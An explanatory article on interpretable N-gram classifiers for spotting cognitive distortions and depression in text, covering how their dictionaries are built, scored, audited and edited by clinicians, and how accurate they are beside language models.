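# Interpretable N-gram Classifiers for Mental-Health Text: Validation, Audit and Editing by Clinicians

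## What N-gram classifiers are and how they are used in mental health

An N-gram classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories by looking for particular words and short phrases. An N-gram is N consecutive words. For example, "fail" is a unigram, "will fail" is a bigram and "will go wrong" is a trigram. For each category, the program has a readable list of N-grams called a dictionary. In mental health, researchers use these classifiers to look for signs of depression, suicide risk and cognitive distortions, the habitual errors of thinking that cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) tries to correct. Advocates say that clinicians can check such a classifier before use, inspect it after updates and correct it by hand.

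Kolonin and Arinicheva (2025), in *Interpretable recognition of cognitive distortions in natural language texts*, demonstrate their classifier on a sentence that a patient might write: "Whatever happens, I feel like she does not believe my words and actions." The sentence has thirteen words, and so thirteen unigrams, twelve bigrams, eleven trigrams and ten four-word sequences. One of the four-word sequences, "she does not believe", matches an entry in the dictionary for mind reading, the distortion in which people assume that they know what others think. A dictionary entry may also have a weight, a number that sets how strongly it counts towards the category. The program uses the matches to compute a score for each category, here 0.72 out of 1 for mind reading, and reports the category if the score is above a detection threshold. This sentence therefore counts as mind reading with a threshold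 of 0.60 but not with one of 0.80.

Matching is literal, so a dictionary that contains "worthless" will miss "unworthy", as Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text Psychometrics*, a guide to measuring psychological states from text. A match also doesn't show whether a thought is accurate. Perhaps the woman in the example really does not believe the writer, in which case there is nothing to correct, but the program cannot determine this from the wording.

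### Why therapists look for distortions in language

The psychiatrist Aaron Beck introduced the concept of cognitive distortions in 1963 to describe how depressed patients think, and David Burns later popularized a list of ten. Shickel, Siegel and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection and Classification of Cognitive Distortions in Mental Health Text*, give an everyday example: "they didn't respond to my text message, they must be ignoring me." An undistorted version would allow that the friends are busy or haven't seen the message. Both versions describe the same event, but the words "must be" in the first express certainty about other people's minds.

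CBT therapists already listen for such words. In *Depressed individuals express more distorted thinking on social media*, Bathina, ten Thij and colleagues (2020) note that therapists often challenge statements with "should" or "must" ("I must never fail") because these express overly rigid rules about the world. A program could plausibly detect distortions by searching for the phrases in which therapists hear them. Bathina and colleagues acknowledge that this inference has limits. People say "literally the worst" about a slow train without thinking in a distorted way, and some distortions may only become apparent during a conversation.

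Researchers also disagree about what the categories are. Sage, Keppens and Yannakoudakis (2025) reviewed 38 computational studies in *A Survey of Cognitive Distortion Detection and Classification in NLP* and found inconsistent lists throughout. The same category is called all-or-nothing thinking, black-and-white thinking, polarized thinking or dichotomous reasoning, and some studies split "jumping to conclusions" into mind reading and fortune-telling without explaining why. Before judging a dictionary, a clinician therefore has to find out which definitions its makers used.

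### From word counts to learned models

In the 1960s, psychologists used the General Inquirer, a program that ran on early commercial computers, to count words from lists that stood for psychological themes. It inspired Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which calculates the percentage of a text's words that fall into each of its preset dictionaries, such as pronouns or negative emotion. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2021), in *From Text to Thought*, credit LIWC with a great deal of productive research but note that a count of positive words cannot show whether the writer meant them ironically or whom they were about.

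In the 2010s researchers began using algorithms to choose the words. Shickel and colleagues sorted passages into 15 cognitive distortions using logistic regression, a statistical method that gives every unigram and bigram a weight for or against a category. They had 7,666 passages from online crowd workers, who were asked to recall a time when they thought in a particular way, and 1,164 journal entries from an online therapy service for college students. Logistic regression did better than the neural networks they tried. They attributed this to the small datasets and to the fact that distortions often appear in common emotional expressions.

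That comparison is out of date because it predates today's large language models. In November 2026, Low and colleagues recommended using language models whenever feasible because they predict better. They still see a use for dictionaries when someone needs a simple, interpretable baseline or a guarantee that certain phrases, such as suicidal language, are always detected. Privacy is another reason to use dictionaries, since the strongest language models run on a company's servers and many services cannot send patients' words there.

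### Where a dictionary comes from

Experts can write a dictionary, an algorithm can learn one from labelled text, or a language model can draft one for experts to check.

Bathina and colleagues published the best-known expert dictionary in this field, with 241 N-grams of one to five words in 12 categories. A panel of nine experts composed and approved it. Rutter, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression*, add that the panel designed the entries together and then required a unanimous vote. The experts wanted the smallest building blocks of distorted statements and avoided topics associated with depression, such as poor sleep. They included "I am a" under labeling because it is hard to call oneself a loser without it, but the entry also matches "I am a nurse". The entries carry no weights, and the categories vary widely in size. Mind reading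 has 72 entries, many of them grammatical variants of one another, while "should" statements have five.

Twelve of the 241 entries never occurred in about ten million tweets. Bathina and colleagues take this as a sign that the list reaches beyond common online language. It may well do so, but unused entries are little help in finding phrases that people do use but the panel missed.

An algorithm learns a dictionary from training data, which are texts that people have already labelled with the right categories. It counts how often each N-gram occurs under each label and keeps those that go with one label more than with others. The results can look sensible. The strongest entries that Shickel and colleagues obtained for mind reading include "assume", "convinced" and "reply", and those for overgeneralization include "never", "always" and "again". But the top ten for the fallacy of fairness,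 the belief that life ought to be fair, include "ticket", and the top ten for "should" statements include "college", presumably because some of the crowd workers wrote about traffic tickets and college. The algorithm can't separate the way people express a distortion from the subjects they happened to write about, but a reader of the dictionary often can.

The third and newest route uses a generative model. Low and colleagues offer a software package in which the model drafts the word list for a psychological construct and human experts then validate it. Kolonin and Arinicheva asked ChatGPT for phrases typical of a given distortion, ran the same prompt in two separate sessions, merged the answers and checked them for hallucinations. They then wrote out variants by hand, adding "he lied" and "they have lied" to "she lies", for example. Their final model combines all three routes, because they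 added the ChatGPT phrases and the expert list of Bathina and colleagues to entries that an algorithm had learned.

### What people use the classifiers for

Most current work compares groups of people. Ten Thij, Mérelle and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service*, translated the expert dictionary into Dutch, had two CBT experts check the translation, and searched for its 265 entries in 71,148 chats from the Dutch suicide helpline 113. Markers of personalizing, the distortion in which people see themselves as the cause of others' bad behavior, were about 20 times as common in help seekers' messages as in counselors'. Some of that gap may come from their roles in the conversation, because every personalizing entry in the English original contains a first-person pronoun ("all my fault", "because of me"), and counselors have little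 reason to write such phrases in these chats.

Anikejeva and Sirts (2026), in *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders*, show why thresholds matter. They applied the English list to about 2.15 million Reddit posts, and 57.7% of the posts matched at least one entry because the list contains common words such as "all" and "nothing". They therefore counted a post as distorted only if it had more matches in at least one category than three quarters of the posts by controls, who were users without a reported diagnosis. By this rule, 29.8% of all posts were distorted, with 44.5% in the diagnosed groups and 28.5% among the controls.

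The same dictionary can fail in a new population. Rutter and colleagues, several of whom had helped create it, tested it on adults aged 50 and over. The markers were not associated with current symptoms on Reddit or Bluesky, or with a depression diagnosis on Reddit. On Bluesky, people with a diagnosis used fewer markers, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age and sex.

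Learned models could also be used with individual patients, though the papers on them mostly only propose this. Shickel and colleagues suggest a tool that alerts therapists when distorted thinking rises or falls between sessions. Kolonin and Arinicheva want their model to run on a therapist's own phone or laptop, so that a client's words stay on that device. Errors are more serious with individuals than in comparisons of groups. Two large groups remain comparable if false matches are equally common in both, but a false match in one client's diary can lead a therapist to pursue a problem the client does not have.

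### Labels, test data and scores

Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy by comparing its output with labels that human annotators gave the same texts. In the public dataset of 2,530 patient texts on which Kolonin and Arinicheva trained their model, two annotators both labeled about 730 texts and chose the same main distortion for only 33.7% of them. A larger dataset built on that one contains the sentence "I couldn't handle the workload, I'm bad at my job" twice, once under overgeneralization and once under labeling. A classifier that must choose one label can't match both, so low agreement between annotators limits the score that any model can be expected to reach.

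The comparison also has to use new texts, because a model can do very well on its training data by relying on chance associations, such as the one with "ticket". Researchers therefore keep a held-out test set of labelled texts that they do not use to build, tune or edit the model. Kolonin and Arinicheva held out 20% of their texts and divided the rest between training and choosing settings such as the threshold. Low and colleagues warn that psychologists often speak of "prediction" when they have only fitted a model to its training data, which is weak evidence of how it will perform on new patients.

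Precision and recall describe a classifier's errors. Suppose 20 of 100 sentences contain mind reading, and a classifier flags 25 sentences, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its detections that are right, is 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of true cases that it detects, is 15 out of 20, or 0.75. A higher threshold usually raises precision but lowers recall. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.67, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all categories, weighted equally.

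Giving each category equal weight, as macro F1 does, makes a large difference when some categories are rare. On the therapy journals, Shickel and colleagues' model had an F1 of 0.56 for mental filtering, which had 386 passages, and zero for blaming, which had 23. Its average F1 was 0.45 when categories were weighted by their number of passages, but its macro F1 was 0.23. Macro F1 is more useful to a service that cares about the rare distortions.

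### Reading the whole model and tracing one decision

An N-gram classifier is interpretable in two senses. Global interpretability means a person can read the whole model. For example, they can open the dictionary for catastrophizing, see "will fail" and "will go wrong", and know which phrases the program will look for in any text. Local interpretability means a person can trace one decision, as when the program highlights "she does not believe" to show why it reported mind reading.

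Low and colleagues describe explainability as how easily a human can simulate what a model does with an input. This is trivial for a plain word count, where a loneliness score of 2 means that the program found two phrases from the loneliness list. A large language model can also give a convincing reason for its answer, but that reason may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Separate methods such as SHAP compute a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for a decision after it has been made. In an N-gram classifier, the phrase highlighted as the explanation is part of the calculation itself.

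Global interpretability weakens as the dictionary grows. The 241 expert entries fit on a page or two, but the settings that Kolonin and Arinicheva recommend for their learned model keep practically all of the unigrams and bigrams that occur with a distortion in the training texts. When they examined their learned dictionaries, they found many "noisy" entries with no apparent connection to distorted thinking. Such a list is still readable, but a busy therapist may not be able to get through it and judge the model.

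### Validation, audit and editing

Kolonin and Arinicheva write that a readable dictionary lets an expert validate or audit the model, remove erroneous entries, and add new ones. These are separate tasks that require different people.

A model should be validated against expert judgment and data before it is used. Therapists, ideally ones who know how the clients in question talk, are well placed to judge whether the entries express the distortion and whether important expressions are missing. A researcher is needed to test the model on held-out, labelled texts from a similar population. The two CBT experts who checked the Dutch translation did the expert review.

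An audit is a planned inspection of a model's entries, errors and changes, with a record of the findings. It can take place while the model is in use, and is particularly needed after an incremental update, which adds training texts without rebuilding the model. A service manager is well placed to schedule the audit, keep the record and decide whether to use the new version, but will need a therapist to read the errors and a researcher to list the changes.

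Editing means deleting, adding, reweighting or recategorizing the model's entries by hand. A therapist may notice, for example, that "ticket" does not belong in a dictionary of distortions. Deleting it takes a few seconds but can change the score of every text that contains the word, so a researcher then has to retest the model on texts that nobody consulted while making the edit.

Kolonin and Arinicheva warn that psychologists may apply such a system without sufficient validation or oversight. They expect the readable dictionary to reduce that risk if the professionals take appropriate care. In their study, they did all the inspecting and editing themselves, without outside clinicians.

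## How the models learn weights, score a text and mark the evidence

The arithmetic of an N-gram classifier is simple enough to redo by hand. Anyone who checks or edits such a model should do so at least once, because some results are surprising. An unrelated word elsewhere in the text can make a detection disappear, and a phrase unrelated to a distortion can have a large weight.

### Learning weights by counting

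Kolonin and Arinicheva start from texts that people have labelled with one or more of ten distortions. Their program splits the texts into sentences and words, strips the punctuation and lists every N-gram up to a maximum length, which they varied from one to five words. For each N-gram and distortion, it then computes a selection metric, which measures how closely the two are associated. They compared nine such metrics.

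UFN ("unique frequency normalized") is the number of texts with the distortion that contain the N-gram, divided by the number of all texts that contain it. "Unique" means that each text counts once, however often it repeats the N-gram. The paper's definition of UFN's denominator is ambiguous, but this reading makes the most sense. FCR ("feature-category relevance") has the same numerator but divides by the sum of the N-gram's counts over the ten distortions, so texts without any distortion are not counted.

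Suppose that "always" occurs in 40 texts, 12 labelled as overgeneralization, 8 as all-or-nothing thinking and 20 as undistorted. Its UFN for overgeneralization is 12/40, or 0.30, and its FCR is 12/20, or 0.60. UFN is lower because its denominator includes the 20 undistorted texts. This is useful in a dataset of real patient texts where 933 of 2,530 have no distortion. UFN did best on that dataset. On a larger dataset that included texts written by ChatGPT, the weighted model did equally well with either metric.

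Both metrics are unreliable for rare phrases. If an N-gram occurs in only one training text, and that text has the label personalization, its UFN and FCR for personalization are both 1, the highest possible value. "Always" scores only 0.30, although its score is based on 40 texts. The high scores of rare phrases may explain how "left leg" got into the learned dictionaries.

The program then drops every pair whose metric falls below an inclusion threshold. The remaining N-grams form the dictionary for that distortion. Every entry counts as 1 in the unweighted model, while the weighted model uses the entry's metric as its weight. Kolonin and Arinicheva recommend the weighted model with UFN, unigrams and bigrams only, and an inclusion threshold of zero, so weak entries stay in the dictionary but have low weights.

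### Matching the longest phrases first

To score a new text, the program starts with the longest N-grams that the model allows and moves through the text from left to right. When it finds an N-gram that is in any of the dictionaries, it credits every category whose dictionary has the entry and marks the words as used. It then repeats the pass with N-grams one word shorter, down to single words, skipping any N-gram that includes a used word.

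Kolonin and Arinicheva call this rule "priority on order", where the order of an N-gram is its number of words. In their example, if the dictionary contains the four-word phrase "not a bad thing", the program ignores "bad thing" and "bad" inside it, which would otherwise count as negative language. The rule lets a dictionary take limited account of context.

The rule also has side effects that are hard to spot by reading a dictionary, because all categories share one record of used words. Suppose "never" is an entry for overgeneralization and someone adds "she never" to the dictionary for mind reading. In "she never listens to me", the longer entry now uses up the word "never", so the text's overgeneralization score falls to zero even though the overgeneralization dictionary hasn't changed. Deleting a long entry has the reverse effect, because the shorter entries inside it start to count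 again.

Longer entries also take priority over shorter ones, regardless of weight. A bigram with a weight of 0.1 counts as 0.2 (two words times 0.1), but it replaces a unigram inside it that would have counted as 0.9. When overlapping entries are equally long, the model uses the leftmost, so in "I never succeed" it counts "I never" instead of "never succeed".

The paper also describes a faster version of the algorithm that uses vector operations. For simplicity, the equations for this version omit the record of used words, so software that implemented them as printed would count words in nested phrases more than once. If a dictionary contained "not a bad thing", "bad thing" and "bad", the four-word phrase would count as seven matched words. An auditor therefore needs to know which version the software runs.

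### From matched words to a score

For each category, the program multiplies the number of words in every match by the entry's weight and adds up the results. The total is C, the weighted count of matched words. With l as the length of the text in tokens, the score is

score = ½ · log10(1 + 100 · C / l)

A token is a word or, in the example below, a punctuation mark. C / l is the matched share of the text. The logarithm stretches the lower end of the scale, so a text with no matches scores 0, one with 9% of its words matched scores 0.50, and one that consists entirely of matches with a weight of 1 scores almost exactly 1. The logarithm never changes which of two texts scores higher. Consistent with this, Kolonin and Arinicheva found that leaving it out changed the best detection threshold but not the accuracy.

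The formula reproduces the published score of 0.72 for "Whatever happens, I feel like she does not believe my words and actions." The matched entry, "she does not believe", has four words, so C is 4 if its weight is 1. The sentence has thirteen words, a comma and a full stop, so l is 15. The matched share is 4/15, or 26.7%, and the score is ½ · log10(27.67), or 0.72. Without the punctuation, l would be 13 and the score 0.75. The model's documentation should state whether punctuation counts towards length, especially as the program strips it during training.

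The four-word entry in this example cannot come from the model that Kolonin and Arinicheva recommend, which contains only unigrams and bigrams. The example shows how the scoring works, but the recommended model would classify that sentence using different entries.

### The same phrase in a longer text

Because the score depends on the matched share, every unmatched word lowers it. Suppose the patient adds, "We had dinner and then watched a film with friends." These ten words and the full stop match nothing. The text now has 26 tokens and its mind-reading score is 0.607, still above a threshold of 0.60. If the patient writes "old friends" instead of "friends", the text has 27 tokens, the score is 0.5995 and the model no longer detects mind-reading. A screen that rounds to two decimals would show this score as 0.60, even though it is below the threshold.

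A threshold of 0.60 amounts to a rule that about 15% of the text must match. For a single match with a weight of 1, this sets a maximum text length:

| Words in the matched entry | Longest text that passes at 0.60 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 tokens |
| 2 | 13 tokens |
| 3 | 20 tokens |
| 4 | 26 tokens |

So a one-word match is enough to flag a short chat message, while a diary page can contain several clear distortions and pass unflagged. The program labels the score "confidence", but a score of 0.72 does not mean a 72% chance that the patient is mind reading.

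This matters most when following one person over time, a use Kolonin and Arinicheva propose. A client who starts to write longer diary entries will tend to get lower scores, and may seem to be improving, even if the number of distorted statements per entry stays the same. Anyone auditing the model should therefore fix the unit of text (a sentence, a message or a whole entry), record its usual length, and test the threshold on texts of that length. Pasting a known distortion into texts of increasing length quickly shows the length at which the model stops detecting it.

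With the recommended weights, a single match is rarely enough to flag a text, so most detections must come from many small contributions. A bigram with a weight of 0.30 counts as only 0.6 of a word, and could pass the threshold alone only in a text of four tokens. Even an uninformative word, spread evenly over the training texts, would have a weight of about 0.11 for overgeneralization, because 277 of the 2,530 texts have that label. A clinician who asks why such a model flagged a text may get a long list of low-weight entries and no single phrase that explains the decision.

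### SS3: frequency, significance and sanction

SS3 is a classifier for texts that arrive over time, such as a person's posts on social media. In *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection*, Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez (2019) trained it on Reddit posts by 83 users who had reported a diagnosis of depression and 403 control users. During training, SS3 only counts how often each word occurs in each category. New texts add to these counts, but they can also shift the weights of words they do not contain.

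From the counts, SS3 computes a weight called the global value, gv, for each word and category. It is the product of three factors:

gv = lv · sg · sn

The local value, lv, measures how common a word is in the category. The model divides the word's count by the count of the category's most frequent word, then raises this ratio to a power σ between 0 and 1. If a word occurs 100 times and the most frequent word occurs 10,000 times, the ratio is 0.01, and a σ of 0.5 gives a local value of 0.1. Without this smoothing, words such as "the" would have much higher local values than rarer but informative words.

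The significance factor, sg, reduces the weight of words that are equally common in all categories. It compares a word's local value in one category with the median of its local values across all categories. If the two are equal, sg is about 0.02. As the local value rises above the median, sg increases along an S-shaped curve, reaching about 0.98 when the difference is λ times the median absolute deviation, a measure of how far the word's values typically lie from their median. A larger λ therefore means that sg needs a larger difference to reach 0.98.

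The sanction factor, sn, penalizes words that are significant for several categories. The factor is 1 if the word is significant for only one category and approaches 0 if the word is significant for all of them. A third setting, ρ, controls how steeply the factor falls.

Burdisso and colleagues illustrate the factors with three invented cases from a classifier of topics:

| Word and category | lv | sg | sn | gv |
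|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", any category | 0.92 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| "bread", food | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| "apple", technology | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The word "the" is the most frequent but gets almost no weight. "Apple" loses about half its local value because it also belongs to other topics.

Depression detection has only two categories, depressed and control, so the published formula for significance uses just two values for each word. Their median lies halfway between them, so each is exactly one median absolute deviation from it, however close together they are. As a result, a word that is very slightly more typical of depressed users gets the same significance as one that only they use. With λ at 1, as in the main experiment, that significance is 0.98. Burdisso and colleagues' plot nevertheless shows very common words with significance near zero, so their program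 probably treats this case differently.

The resulting weights are readable, but some need explaining. The 100 words with the highest values for depression included "psychiatrist", "suicidal" and the drug names "Prozac" and "Zoloft". They also included a group of terms from the online game Dota, such as "gank" and "wards". Burdisso and colleagues suggest that this group could be a new theme but say that mental-health professionals need to analyse it. It may equally be due to chance, since a few keen players among 83 people could produce it.

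### From words to posts to a person

For each category, SS3 adds the values of the words in a sentence, then the values of the sentences in a paragraph, and so on up to the whole document. In a published example, two sentences about a computer have technology values of 3.45 and 0.20 and business values of 0.10 and 1.90, so the document gets 3.65 for technology and 2.00 for business. Users can replace addition with another operation, such as the maximum or the average.

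The simplest decision rule for depression flags a person as soon as the running total for "depressed" exceeds the total for "control". SS3 does not divide by length, so words with no value for either category change nothing, unlike in Kolonin and Arinicheva's model. Earlier evidence for "control" can delay detection, however. One user in the study wrote about wanting to kill themselves in their 60th post, but the depressed total did not exceed the control total until the 66th. A rule based on accumulated totals could be too slow on its own for a service that screens for suicide risk.

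Burdisso and colleagues also tried a second rule, which flags a person if the depressed total has just grown at least four times as fast as the control total. This rule caught a user whom the first had missed, but it also produced false alarms when both totals had hardly moved. For example, if the control total grows by 0.01, growth of 0.04 in the depressed total is enough to flag someone.

### How τ-SS3 chooses phrases

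The original SS3 treats a sentence as separate words, so it scores "kill" and "myself" individually. *τ-SS3* (Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez, 2019) extends the model to phrases of up to three words. The weight formula stays the same, except that the local value compares a phrase with the most frequent phrase of the same length.

τ-SS3 stores its counts for each category in a prefix tree, in which every path from the root spells out an N-gram. After training on "Mobile APIs, for mobile developers", the tree has a branch for "mobile" with a count of 2. From it grow two smaller branches, "APIs" and "developers", for the bigrams "mobile APIs" and "mobile developers". Another branch runs from "for" through "mobile" to "developers". There is no branch for "APIs for", because the comma ends the phrase.

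To save memory, the program prunes the trees after every million words, removing N-grams with a count of 10 or less. A phrase that occurs ten times in every million words would be removed each time, however long the training ran. An important phrase that an expert finds missing from the dictionary may therefore still have occurred in the training texts.

When τ-SS3 reads a new sentence, it follows the branches from the current word and selects the N-gram with the highest weight in any category. In "Machine learning is being widely used", the candidates include "machine" and "machine learning". It selects "machine learning", which has a weight of 0.23 for technology, and continues from "is". Kolonin and Arinicheva's program would have taken the longest entry regardless of weight. If it has an entry for "never mind", for example, it doesn't count "never" separately in that phrase, whereas τ-SS3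 selects "never" if that word has the higher weight.

According to its documentation, the software package PySS3 computes the significance factor and the final weight with modified methods by default, and a user has to select the published formulas by name. PySS3 also has a fourth setting, α, which its *The SS3 Classification Model* describes as the minimum value a word needs to count. Two teams could therefore train "SS3" on the same texts and get different weights. To check what a given installation computes, an auditor can use a command that prints an N-gram's frequency, all three factors and its final weight.

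### Logistic regression

Logistic regression, which Shickel and colleagues used for cognitive distortions, also adds up weights but learns them differently. The program multiplies each N-gram's count, sometimes adjusted for the N-gram's rarity, by a weight, which can be negative. It adds the results to a constant b and converts the total z into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−z). Suppose b is −2 and the weights of "worthless" and "always" are 1.5 and 0.8. A text with one of each has a total of 0.3 and a probability of 57%. Training adjusts all the weights together until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The weight of "always" therefore depends on which other N-grams are in the model, whereas UFN uses only the counts of "always" itself.

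### What a highlight shows exactly

All these models add up contributions from N-grams in the text and apply at most a simple conversion to the sum, so highlighting the matched entries shows exactly which N-grams contributed to the score. Anyone can recompute the score with a pocket calculator from the entries' weights, plus the text length for Kolonin and Arinicheva's model or the constant b for logistic regression.

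Display settings can reduce this exactness. *PySS3* (Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez, 2019) describes a tool that colors phrases, sentences and paragraphs in proportion to their values. Another function in the PySS3 package extracts the pieces of text behind a decision. By default, it leaves out pieces with a value below 0.01 and includes three words on either side of each match. A reader could easily mistake these neighboring words for evidence.

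A text with no highlights is weak evidence that the writer is well. Even perfect highlighting marks only what the program matched, so it misses any distortion expressed in words outside the dictionary. Some writers also reveal little to match. When Burdisso and colleagues examined the depressed users whom SS3 had missed, they found that some wrote about sports or music and gave hardly any sign of depression in their posts.

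The models can also miss negation. If the catastrophizing entry "will fail" has a weight of 1, Kolonin and Arinicheva's model scores "I will fail." at 0.85 and "I do not think I will fail." at 0.71, and highlights "will fail" in both. A longer entry that includes the negation could override the match, as "not a bad thing" overrides "bad", but someone has to think of adding it, and a model limited to bigrams cannot store an entry that long.

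The model also cannot distinguish the writer's beliefs from someone else's. "My father always said I will fail" matches even though the writer may disagree with the father, and so does an ironic "one typo and I will fail the whole degree". Tense causes a similar problem. In the post about suicide, Burdisso and colleagues show "I was feeling" and "kill myself" as marked phrases. In the same passage, the user writes about now seeing a therapist and finding it somewhat helpful. A clinician who reads only the marked phrases would miss that the worst period may be over.

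The evidence for other categories is usually missing too. SS3 flags a person because one total exceeds another, but the published highlights show only the words that count towards depression. The code for Kolonin and Arinicheva's example sorts the distortions by score and prints only the top one, so a reader can't tell whether another scored almost as high. Printing the scores of all categories, with their matches and the length of the text, would fix this with almost no extra work. Experiments with clinicians would need to test whether they then judge the cases better.

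### When a weight in a regression misleads

A highlighted entry in a logistic regression contributed to the score, but it may be unrelated to the distortion. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of "important": influencing the model's output, and being statistically related to what the model is supposed to predict. A suppressor variable influences the output without having that statistical relation. It improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

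N-gram counts can produce suppressors easily, because short N-grams are contained in longer ones. Suppose a regression has to detect overgeneralization from the counts of "never" and "never mind". People write "never mind" equally often with and without the distortion, but each time they do, the count of "never" goes up as well. Four texts are enough to show the effect:

| Text | Count of "never" | Count of "never mind" | Difference |
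|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Distorted | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Undistorted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undistorted | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Never" alone cannot separate the first text from the last. Subtracting the count of "never mind" from the count of "never" separates all four, so the best linear model gives "never" a weight of 1 and "never mind" a weight of −1. "Never mind" occurs in one distorted and one undistorted text, but a clinician who sees its negative weight would naturally conclude that people who write it are less likely to overgeneralize. If the clinician deletes the phrase as irrelevant, the model will count every "never mind" as a sign of overgeneralization.

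Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described the same problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In one of their examples, the first channel measures a brain signal plus the heartbeat, the second measures only the heartbeat, and the best classifier subtracts the second from the first. The weights are even more misleading in another example, where the first channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer and the second only 0.04. The optimal classifier still gave the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct answer. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

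Their remedy for linear models is to convert the weights into what they call activation patterns. In a model with a single output, a feature's pattern value measures how that feature, taken alone, varies with the output. In the table above, "never" varies with the output and "never mind" does not, so the pattern value of "never mind" is zero. An auditor could list this value beside each weight or, more simply, list how many texts with and without the distortion contain the entry.

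Haufe, Wilming and colleagues later argued in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) that models considered interpretable share this problem with post-hoc explanations. SHAP and several other popular methods also assign importance to suppressors, so running SHAP on a regression would not reveal that "never mind" is a suppressor. Limiting the number of entries gives experts less to check, but those that remain may still include suppressors. Haufe and colleagues conclude that experts cannot simply accept or reject a model based on whether its important features match their expectations.

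This objection is weaker for Kolonin and Arinicheva's weights, which the program computes for one N-gram at a time. In the four texts above, "never mind" has a UFN of 0.50 for overgeneralization because half of the texts containing it are distorted. The weight is easier to read, but the drawback is that no entry can count against a category, so "never mind" still adds to the score for overgeneralization. It adds 1.00 (two words times 0.50), more than a genuine "never", which has a UFN of 0.67 because two of the three texts containing it are distorted.

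## How accurate the models are beside deep-learning models

A readable model is hard to justify if another model makes far fewer mistakes. The main alternatives to N-gram classifiers are language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and take account of word order and context. In an experiment on cognitive distortions, the best N-gram model scored about as well as the small language models tested. But the labels in that experiment were unreliable, and the language models were weak by today's standards.

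### Ten distortions in 2,530 texts

Kolonin and Arinicheva ran their main comparison on their dataset of 2,530 patient texts. In each of three runs, they trained their model on about 1,600 texts, used about 400 others to choose its settings, and measured macro F1 on about 500 held-out texts.

They compared it with the expert dictionary of Bathina and colleagues and with four language models. One was RoBERTa, a 2019 model that another team had trained on the same dataset. The other three were newer models that follow written instructions: Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion each.

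| Model | Learned from this dataset? | Macro F1 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams with weights | Yes | 0.38 | 0.34–0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | No | 0.37 | 0.34–0.42 |
| RoBERTa | Yes | 0.32 | Not given |
| N-grams without weights | Yes | 0.31 | Not given |
| Qwen 2 (7B) | No | 0.29 | 0.16–0.44 |
| Expert dictionary | No | 0.29 | 0.20–0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | No | 0.12 | 0.10–0.15 |

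The weighted N-gram model has the highest average, but its range lies almost entirely within that of Qwen 2.5, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two is better.

The lead over RoBERTa is larger but depends on a recalculation. The other team had reported an average F1 of 0.45, which would put RoBERTa ahead. Kolonin and Arinicheva could not reproduce that figure from the team's scores for individual distortions, which average 0.32 without the "no distortion" category. They suspect that the 0.45 gives common categories more weight. They also could not determine whether the team had tested RoBERTa on texts also used for tuning. Tuning and testing on the same texts raised their own model's score from 0.38 to 0.44. Such an overlap would have raised RoBERTa's score too, so it can't explain why RoBERTa came out behind.

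The newer language models were prompted to act as a therapist experienced in CBT and choose the labels that applied from a list of distortions. They were at a disadvantage because the prompt included no definitions or examples and the models had not been fine-tuned (trained further on labelled texts). Qwen 2.5 therefore matched the N-gram model without seeing any of the 1,600 texts used to train that model. A service with no labelled texts could reasonably see this as a reason to use Qwen.

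All three models also date from 2024 and are far smaller than those companies now offer. To protect clients' privacy, Kolonin and Arinicheva left out models that run on a company's servers. That restriction is sensible for their intended use, but it means their result provides no evidence about the strongest models.

On a laptop with a graphics card, the language models took about 4,000 times as long per text as the N-gram model. If the N-gram model took a thousandth of a second, for example, a language model would take four seconds. At that speed, a language model would be too slow to search ten million posts on that laptop, but fast enough for a therapist checking one diary entry.

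None of the scores in the table is high. At the recommended threshold, the N-gram model found every true case of five of the ten distortions, but its precision across all ten ranged from 0.22 to 0.50. So at least half of its detections were wrong for every distortion, and almost four in five were wrong for the worst one. Kolonin and Arinicheva also report an F1 of zero for at least one distortion in one split, which is impossible with the precision and recall they give, so the figures must come from different runs.

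The learned models scored much higher on a second dataset, which adds 2,000 texts written by GPT-4. The weighted N-gram model reached 0.85 there, against 0.76 for RoBERTa. The expert dictionary, which learns nothing from the training texts, fell from 0.29 to 0.24. The learned models probably picked up phrases GPT-4 often uses, since the dictionary should have improved too if the added texts expressed distortions more clearly. Kolonin and Arinicheva themselves warn that the synthetic texts in effect have a single author, and that a model could learn that author's style instead of the distortions. Sage and colleagues add that the synthetic data generalized poorly to the messier language of real users. The 0.85 is therefore not a useful estimate of how the model would do with patients.

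### What the annotators' disagreement implies

Shreevastava and Foltz (2021), in *Detecting Cognitive Distortions from Patient-Therapist Interactions*, created the labels for the real texts. They started from a public collection of anonymous questions that licensed therapists had answered. Annotators read only the patients' questions, chose a dominant distortion or "no distortion" for each, and could add a second distortion if the choice was hard.

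Two annotators both labelled roughly 730 of the texts. They agreed on the type of distortion in 33.7% of these, or about 40% when second choices also count. They agreed on whether a text was distorted at all in 61% of cases, which is only modestly better than chance. The annotators found distortions in about 61% of all texts, and two people who labelled 61% of texts "distorted" at random would agree 52% of the time.

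Shreevastava and Foltz's best program had an F1 of 0.79 on the simpler task of telling distorted from undistorted texts. If that F1 was calculated for the distorted texts, a program that called every text distorted would score 0.76.

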